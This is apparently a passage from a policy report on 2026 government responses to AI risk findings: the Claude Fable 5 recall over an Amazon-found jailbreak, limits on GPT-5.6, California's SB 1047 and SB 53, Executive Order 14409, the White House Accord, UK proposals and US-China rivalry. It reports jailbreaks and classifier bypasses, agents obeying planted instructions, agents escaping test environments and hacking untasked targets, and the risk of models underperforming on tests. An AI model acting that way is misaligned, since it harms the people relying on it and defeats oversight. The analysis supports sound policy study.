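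Anthropic complained that Commerce had followed no transparent process and had given the company only verbal evidence. It did not object to the government having the power to block models. Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived, provided that it rested on outside assessment and had protections against favouritism.

### What did Amazon's finding show?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the government's case under his own name. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused because he did not consider the risk serious. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government believed the jailbreak gave users of Fable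 5 the abilities of Mythos.

Anthropic's first statement described the result as a small number of minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. On 30 June, after reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which it had not mentioned on 12 June. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

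Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, since defenders need AI models to do this kind of work. Her opinion carries weight because most commentators had not seen the report. But Anthropic gave it to her, and it had an obvious reason to choose its readers carefully during the dispute.

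Much of the disagreement comes down to what each side compared Fable 5 with. Officials compared it with the safe product that Anthropic had promised, and by that standard any bypass was a failure. Anthropic compared it with what an attacker could already use. For estimating harm, Anthropic's comparison is the right one. In the terms of the earlier risk formula, with g for the model's cooperation and p for the attack's success, the risk that a jailbreak adds is roughly proportional to

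g × (p with Fable 5 − p with the best alternative).

A jailbreak raises g, but the attacker gains nothing by using Fable 5 if the second term is zero. Anthropic's tests suggest that the term was close to zero for the flaws in Amazon's report.

The tests do not quite settle the matter, because they covered what Amazon's researchers had done with the bypass, and someone else might have been able to do more with it. If the same method had worked on harder targets, where Fable 5 is far better than Haiku 4.5, the second term would have been large. Anthropic maintains that the method exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, and that the bypass only worked on requests that are unlikely to be dangerous but that its classifiers block as a precaution. That may well be right, but Anthropic is assessing its own product. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the National Security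 Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and saw sufficient evidence of a serious vulnerability, but the official gave no technical reason that outsiders could check.

On the public evidence, Anthropic had the stronger technical argument. Its wider point is also hard to answer. Anthropic believes that every model on the market is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models on this ground alone would have to recall all of them. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, four members of Congress asked whether the worrying capability was unique to Fable 5 and whether Commerce had judged other models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

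### Why one report outweighed thousands of hours of testing

Amazon's finding was consistent with the earlier tests. The testers had looked for a universal jailbreak and found none, and Anthropic had said at the launch that narrower ones would probably turn up. An official who had read the launch post closely should have been only slightly more worried after hearing about a narrower one.

UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak was arguably worse news than Amazon's finished but narrow one, since a universal jailbreak would give access to most of what the safeguards protect. The result came from a government institute with long experience of this work and was public from 9 June, yet there is no sign that it prompted anyone in Washington to act. The comparison is imperfect, because Amazon could demonstrate its jailbreak and the British testers had not finished theirs. Still, it seems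 likely that how the findings reached Washington mattered. Jassy could speak directly to Bessent, who was already leading the administration's response to Mythos because he feared attacks on the financial system.

Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, so officials had reason to believe a warning that could lose Amazon money if the government shut down Anthropic's best product. But Amazon also sells its own AI models, which gave officials a reason to be wary. It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered the information. A source told Politico that the company was answering a government request for feedback on the new model, and Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* notes that Amazon may have run its tests either independently or at the White House's request.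 Amazon says it does not discuss such conversations.

However, Jassy's standing cannot be the whole explanation. Officials acted against only one developer, even though Jassy told Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources, that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that this dispute played any part in the June decision. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right. His reaction shows that at least one cabinet member connected the two, but not that he influenced the order.

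The dispute over access to Mythos is a more likely influence. Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations that it planned to add to Project Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. All of this comes from anonymous sources in the Washington Post, as relayed by Herrera and Nolan and by Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. Gizmodo also repeats the newspaper's disclosure that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman, which matters because the story makes Amazon's warning look less decisive.

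The suspicion of Chinese access has even less support. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person, who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group this was or how the White House had learned of it. It may simply have been the South Korean company, and the firm that press accounts named has denied any link with China. Anthropic says that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. In repeating the claim, Financial Express added that the group used the same jailbreak that Amazon found, which Albergotti's article does not say.

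Lutnick's order also covered Mythos 5, which is better evidence than any of these sources that officials were worried about who was using the models. Anthropic had already removed Mythos 5's hacking safeguards for its vetted users, so the Fable 5 jailbreak didn't change what they could do with it. Fear of the jailbreak alone therefore gave officials no reason to restrict Mythos 5. Officials working in a hurry may instead have named both because they are the same underlying model. But Lutnick's later decisions fit the concern about access. He restored Mythos 5 first, and only for institutions on an approved list.

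Amazon's report therefore probably determined when the government acted. Without it, officials would have had no new reason to recall a model that government testers had examined before its launch. The order's scope and harshness seem to be due more to the earlier dispute. The same report about a company officials trusted might have led only to a request for a fix.

### What Anthropic gave up

Talks began the next day and had stalled by 16 June. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can build.

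On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and public bodies to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the Commerce Department had assessed "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place. He also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for both models. Fable 5 stayed offline until Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day.

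By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it does not give any figures or say when CAISI tested the old ones. If CAISI did think so highly of the original safeguards, its tests support Anthropic's view that the shutdown was unnecessary, and they cannot on their own explain why the government changed its mind.

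Anthropic's promises presumably explain the rest. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. It offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, computing power for their research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Some of this extended nearly two years of work with American agencies.

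Anthropic did not concede that the bypass had been dangerous, and the government did not get safeguards that nobody could break. Anthropic also began drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
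- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. If officials had been using such a scale on 12 June, they would have needed other grounds for the order. A shared scale is a sensible idea, but developers have an interest in one that rates most jailbreaks as minor. The government has not said it will be bound by this one.

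### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and that the government had not previously asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners.

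Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and had expected to stagger the release, but had not anticipated restrictions this tight. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. In public, OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary and temporary, and Fortune (2026) quotes it saying such a process should not become the "long-term default".

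The limits lasted less than two weeks. On 8 July OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 would be available to everyone the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) first described this as a green light from the administration, and a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official was legally correct, since Trump's order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing, but the statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. OpenAI had also just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market in under five hours, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than voluntary.

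The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence against the theory that the government was only punishing Anthropic, because officials also restricted OpenAI, a rival they got on with better. They were gentler with OpenAI, sending it a request before its launch, whereas they had sent Anthropic an order after its launch. The request apparently did not depend on any particular test result. Officials were worried about how good such models had become at finding software flaws, and they had not finished building a procedure for testing the models.

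## Which risk findings have become standing rules?

The limits that American officials placed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026 ended within weeks, and each applied to one company. A standing rule covers every developer above some threshold, including developers whose models nobody has tested yet. It may require developers to disclose their plans, test results or accidents, to let outsiders test their models, or not to train or release a model that is too dangerous. In the United States and Britain, findings about AI risk have led mostly to disclosure and voluntary testing. California's legislature passed a rule of the third kind in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

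### Counting calculations

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, when the government had almost no tests of its own. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of their red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model do harm. The order required only disclosure and did not forbid developers to release a model that did badly.

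Biden's officials were worried about models that could help amateurs make weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. They had no agreed way to measure any of these, so they counted calculations instead. Until the Commerce Department came up with something better, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take

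10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or under 12 days, to train a model that reached the main threshold.

Computing power is a crude but convenient measure of danger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. A model also can't lower the figure by performing badly on purpose. But computing power doesn't reflect safeguards, so a computing threshold would have treated Claude Fable 5 and the less protected Claude Mythos 5 identically.

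In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous summer, so test results are unlikely to have influenced it. The change of government ended the proposed rule without anyone having to show that the models were safe.

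### What changed between California's two bills?

SB 1047, which the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, went much further than Biden's order and contained all three duties. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, report safety incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

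Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and he asked a group of experts to provide that analysis.

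Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led that group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, a system for reporting accidents, and independent risk assessments. They also found, based partly on developers' reports about their own models, that the evidence of danger from weapons and loss of control had grown since the veto. Anthropic and OpenAI made their precautionary decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent around the same time.

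Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first, SB 1047. Large developers must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers, but it does not require yearly audits or a shutdown mechanism, and it does not ban the release of unreasonably risky models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost a developer 10% of the price of the computing power used to train the model. That penalty might have been around $10 million for even the cheapest models the bill covered.

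The burden a bill imposed seems to have mattered more to Newsom than the evidence of risk. The evidence had become more worrying by the time of SB 53, yet that bill imposed a lighter burden than the one he had rejected. If weak evidence had been his main obstacle, one would expect SB 53 to be at least as strict. SB 53 also did not address his complaint about size. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which arguably made it more focused on big companies than the first bill.

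Newsom could reasonably argue that missing a dangerous small model does less harm in a transparency law, because such a law gives no assurance that anything is safe. He may also have concluded from the experts' report that the state should do something, even if not that it should be able to block a release, which would be conceptual use in Weiss's sense. The evidence, the burden and the politics all changed within a year. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of these changes.

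SB 53 also contains a duty to stop, though a weaker one than SB 1047's. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If the framework commits the developer to halting development at some threshold, as OpenAI's did for Critical models, that commitment has some legal force, but the developer sets the threshold and judges whether a model has reached it. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Because developers can be penalized for breaking their commitments, they have a reason to promise less.

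### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's own attempt at a federal rule was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which he signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published three days later. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides whether a model hacks well enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme that lets developers show such a model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government.

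The text sets a maximum of 30 days for review, and the period ends when the first partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Press reports often shortened this to 30 days' review before release, which is stronger than what the text says.

The order also has a clause that rules out reading the section it appears in as authorising compulsory licensing. This is narrower than a ban on such licensing, which is how the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* describes it. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later to restrict Fable 5.

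The order's compulsory parts apply only to the government. Within 30 days the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had to issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Although the order responds to the fear that AI models can hack, its provisions for the models' developers are voluntary. UK AISI had similarly responded to its Mythos Preview results by advising organisations to improve their defences.

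#### Did Mythos cause the order?

The order doesn't name a model or cite a test. In the purpose section, Trump refers only to "new national security considerations" that come with advanced capabilities. Journalists connected the order to Mythos. Tom's Hardware said the order was clearly a response to Mythos and other increasingly powerful models, and Style Magazine's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, a reposted CNN report, said such models had "spooked government and Wall Street". Neither passage quotes an official giving Mythos as the reason.

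The content of Trump's order is better evidence. Biden's order covered biological weapons and loss of human control as well as hacking, but the testing in Trump's order covers only hacking. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public two months earlier because of its hacking ability. Trump's order also gives a large role to the Treasury, whose secretary was leading the response to Mythos. Mythos therefore very probably influenced what the order covered.

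It did not determine how strict the order was. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have required vetting before release. According to the Washington Examiner, a later version asked for up to 90 days' access. Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it because he did not like "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed twelve days later asked for up to 30 days' access. NOTUS describes several weeks of argument over preparing agencies for AI's disruptive effects versus regulating technology companies lightly.

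During those same weeks, in May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had done better than the first on the institute's simulated networks. The rule was weakened even as the evidence became more alarming, as had happened in California.

#### A framework nobody outside can read

A White House official confirmed that the voluntary scheme was ready by 3 August but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House invited companies to discuss it the next day. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration did not publish the document, the measures it would use in testing or a start date.

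There is a good reason to keep some of this secret. If the exact test were public, developers could train models to do badly on it, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. But secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether a model has crossed the threshold or whether officials acted when it did.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that take no money from the developers they would assess. This would help with technical errors but do less about political pressure, because many of these centres depend on the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. The Federation also wants public criteria for trusted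 partners. Without them, officials could reward friendly companies with early access and shut out others. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly warned that the scheme could be used against developers in conflict with the administration.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, points out that a voluntary scheme will miss models if major developers decline to join, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short. It also suggests that Congress look at how the action against Anthropic affects companies' willingness to comply. The action could lead a developer to show officials a model early so that a jailbreak doesn't surprise them after launch, or to withhold the model because it has seen that officials who learn of a weakness can take a product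 off the market the same evening.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised four things, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an account in a partisan outlet, quotes at length:

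- to monitor its models during training and use for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to make sure that they do not break into systems;
- to give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess it too;
- to have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

This promise to be tested covers more than the June order because it includes biology, chemistry and a model's own behaviour. The Hugging Face attack two months earlier probably influenced the promise about breaking into systems, although the quoted passages mention no incident. Models' ability to hack had been a known worry since at least April, and evidence emerged over the summer that they would hack targets nobody had told them to attack.

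The Accord gives the government much less than Biden's order did. The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's board, and the company has not promised to send it to officials or publish it. The Accord sets no threshold for when the board should hold a model back. The companies also have no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company's clean report may mean something quite different from another's. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

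Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". That describes the enforcement fairly but understates the value of the audits. In November, partly to honour its White House commitments, OpenAI promised deep access to evaluators, who could find problems that the company had missed. The Accord also leaves room for legislation, since "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified them unchanged, American developers would be legally required to undergo testing, but there would still be no rule about what happens when they fail.

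### What a British committee proposed

Britain has the opposite arrangement from the one in Executive Order 14409. Its testers publish much of what they find but have no legal powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026) that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block releases that pose unacceptable risks.

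A second parliamentary committee, on business, innovation, science and trade, took evidence on 13 October. It first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned UK AISI and senior officials, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

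According to a summary of the hearings by SCL, a British society for technology law, the former employees described commercial pressure and said that contracts and financial arrangements discourage staff from speaking up. The developers assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the committee found that each company uses different thresholds and judges for itself whether its models meet them, so "unsafe" has no common meaning. It also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access and that nobody can reliably recall some models once people have copied them widely.

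The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in British law, most of which correspond to one of the three duties:

- **Disclosure:** no mandatory reporting of incidents, and too little protection for whistleblowers.
- **Testing:** no legal power to get access to models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, and no required evidence of safety before release.
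- **Stopping:** too few controls on training, containment and internal use, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and weak safeguards for releases that a developer cannot reverse.
- **The rest:** no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable, and inadequate liability and compensation.

The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. Under the bill, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use.

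This division makes sense because UK AISI's staff are good at testing models but have no particular authority to decide how much risk of disaster the public should bear in exchange for useful software. It also avoids the circularity of OpenAI's framework. But under this scheme, ministers could set the acceptable risk high to attract investment, and neither UK AISI nor the regulator could overrule them.

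Jurisdiction is a harder problem because, as the committee concedes, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it could not pause a training run in California or do much about a downloadable Chinese model after release. The committee therefore wants ministers to pursue an international convention without delaying British rules.

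The report's economic argument is also weaker than its legal one. The committee calculates from OECD figures that AI could leave the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that people won't adopt AI they don't trust. But the estimate does not measure how much of that gain depends on safety rules, or how much the rules would cost.

The committee's case also relies heavily on past incidents. Its summary cites AI agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. OpenAI had also responded more to a breach than to warnings.

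Eleven days after the report came out, UK AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter aloud to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript. The institute warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development, but called the eventual outcome "highly uncertain". It believed AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

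Risk assessments rarely reach government as directly as the letter that Prime Minister Burnham read to Parliament the day after he received it. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants developers to disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how developers manage those risks. So far he has asked companies to do this but has not required it. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, believes Burnham adopted many of the principles in Byrne's report. That seems right about disclosure and testing, but Burnham's four guardrails did not include a regulator that can halt a release.

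### Who has to act on a bad result?

| Rule or proposal | Disclose | Be tested | Stop | What officials must do after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Yes | No | No | Nothing specified |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | Yes, by a yearly audit | Yes | Nothing, though the attorney general could have sued |
| SB 53 (2025) | Yes | No | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | Nothing, though the attorney general can seek a penalty |
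| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | No | Voluntary | No | Decide whether the model is "covered" |
| White House Accord (2026) | Only to the company's board | Voluntary | No | Nothing |
| *Guardrails for growth* (2026, proposal) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not settled, though a regulator could pause, prohibit or suspend |

None of the four measures that took effect contains a general duty to stop, and the two that involve outside testing are voluntary. Of all six measures, only SB 1047 came close to becoming a law against releasing a dangerous model, and even it would not have required the attorney general to act. Executive Order 14409 does require the NSA's director to make a decision, but the only consequence is that the government may ask to see the model.

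Even the European Commission's power to restrict a model's market access is one that it may use, and no particular finding obliges it to.

There are good reasons to leave officials some discretion. A rule that banned any model above a fixed score would depend heavily on a test that may be small, out of date or easy to cheat on. Where testing is voluntary, developers could also avoid the rule by not submitting their models. If the NSA had to block every model that crossed its secret threshold, for example, the rule would restrict only the companies that cooperated. An automatic duty to stop therefore needs compulsory testing first, so the British committee's demand for legal access to models matters as much as its demand for a power to halt them.

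Complete discretion lets officials ignore a serious finding or overreact to a minor one, as Washington's uneven response to the UK AISI and Amazon findings on Fable 5 suggests. A rule could prevent some of this without imposing an automatic ban. It might require officials who receive a result above a published threshold to decide within a fixed period whether to act, and to give their reasons in public even if they decide to do nothing. The Commons committee's proposal comes nearest to this, since it would entitle companies, the public and Parliament to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and who acts when a developer breaches them.

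## When do alarming findings lead to more competition?

A finding that a model is dangerous usually also shows that it is powerful. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defenses than its earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released that summer, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

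Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to AISI's results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A government that wanted to break into other countries' networks could see the same results as a reason to acquire the models. Anyone using the results should take into account that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human was defending the network, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

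An alarming finding about an AI model gives readers a reason to compete only if they also believe that having such a model brings an advantage over others, or that somebody less careful will soon have one. American officials and AI developers have expressed both beliefs.

### Who may test an American model?

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico's reporting, cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

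A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies". The first is a reasonable precaution, since patching takes time and a model without safeguards could leak from any organisation that holds it. The second amounts to treating the model as a national asset.

The timing also weakens the case for the precaution. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. If these were the models the White House had in mind, as Kelly suggests, the companies' customers had them before the British testers did. The request may still have reduced the risk of a leak, since testers often receive versions without safeguards, but it delayed any warning the testers might have given.

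The official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model, while Bloomberg called it a change, and the evidence is mixed. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. American agencies may have seen the model first. De Zoete also acknowledged that AISI had not received Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. By July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) was already describing an administration that dictated which companies could use new models.

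On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the change the next day. He said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that he did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

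Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers spoke to technology executives, while the Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying (NDTV Profit, carrying Bloomberg's report). Neither explanation involves new evidence about the models. Narayan said he was confident the testing would continue, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

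This is fairly good evidence that officials treat dangerous models as national assets, but weak evidence that alarm leads to competition. Britain is an ally with no major AI developer of its own, and the White House relented within weeks. The request also gave no American developer an obvious advantage.

#### Foreign reactions to the Fable 5 shutdown

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gave Chinese developers a selling point. Within 24 hours of the American order, Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.2, a downloadable model with no regional restrictions, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*. Zhipu's founder, Jie Tang, called the restriction of frontier models "deeply regrettable", and the company presented the order as proof that foreign customers could not rely on American models. Moonshot AI released a downloadable model, Kimi K2.7-Code, the same day. Zhipu's shares closed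 33% higher the following Monday.

The newsletter AI Central gives little sourcing for this account. Even if every detail is right, the American order can't have caused Zhipu to build GLM-5.2, because a model with 744 billion parameters can't be trained in a day. The order may have affected when Zhipu announced the model, and it certainly affected how Zhipu sold it. The rise in the share price is ambiguous too, because investors learned about the model and the order at almost the same time.

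The sales argument is still a good one, because no government can switch off a model that customers have already downloaded. Each American restriction therefore gives foreign buyers a reason to choose downloadable models, and Chinese companies make many of the best ones. AI Central also claims that the order cut Chinese developers off from Claude's answers, which it says they had used heavily as training data. If so, the order made their next models harder to build, even as it helped them find customers.

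### How far behind is China?

American and British evaluators also compare their own countries' models, or their allies', with Chinese ones. In September 2025 CAISI published its first evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, two months after the White House's AI Action Plan asked for such work. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

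CAISI also tested safeguards. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the same model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, used its safety evaluation of DeepSeek to promote American products, announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. The results support a warning to customers, since an agent that obeys planted instructions is a poor choice for managing an inbox, but they provide much less evidence about whether America should develop AI faster.

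Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a smaller gap. It reported in July 2026 that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

An official could draw opposite conclusions from the British numbers. One official might conclude that China is catching up, so American developers should hurry. Another might conclude that in about half a year anyone will be able to download whatever an American developer releases today, probably with weak safeguards, so defenders should use the time to fix their systems. No official appears to have cited the 4-to-7-month figure as the reason for a particular policy.

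The closest example of alarming findings leading to more competition is a remark by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 20 November 2026. He argued that American companies needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

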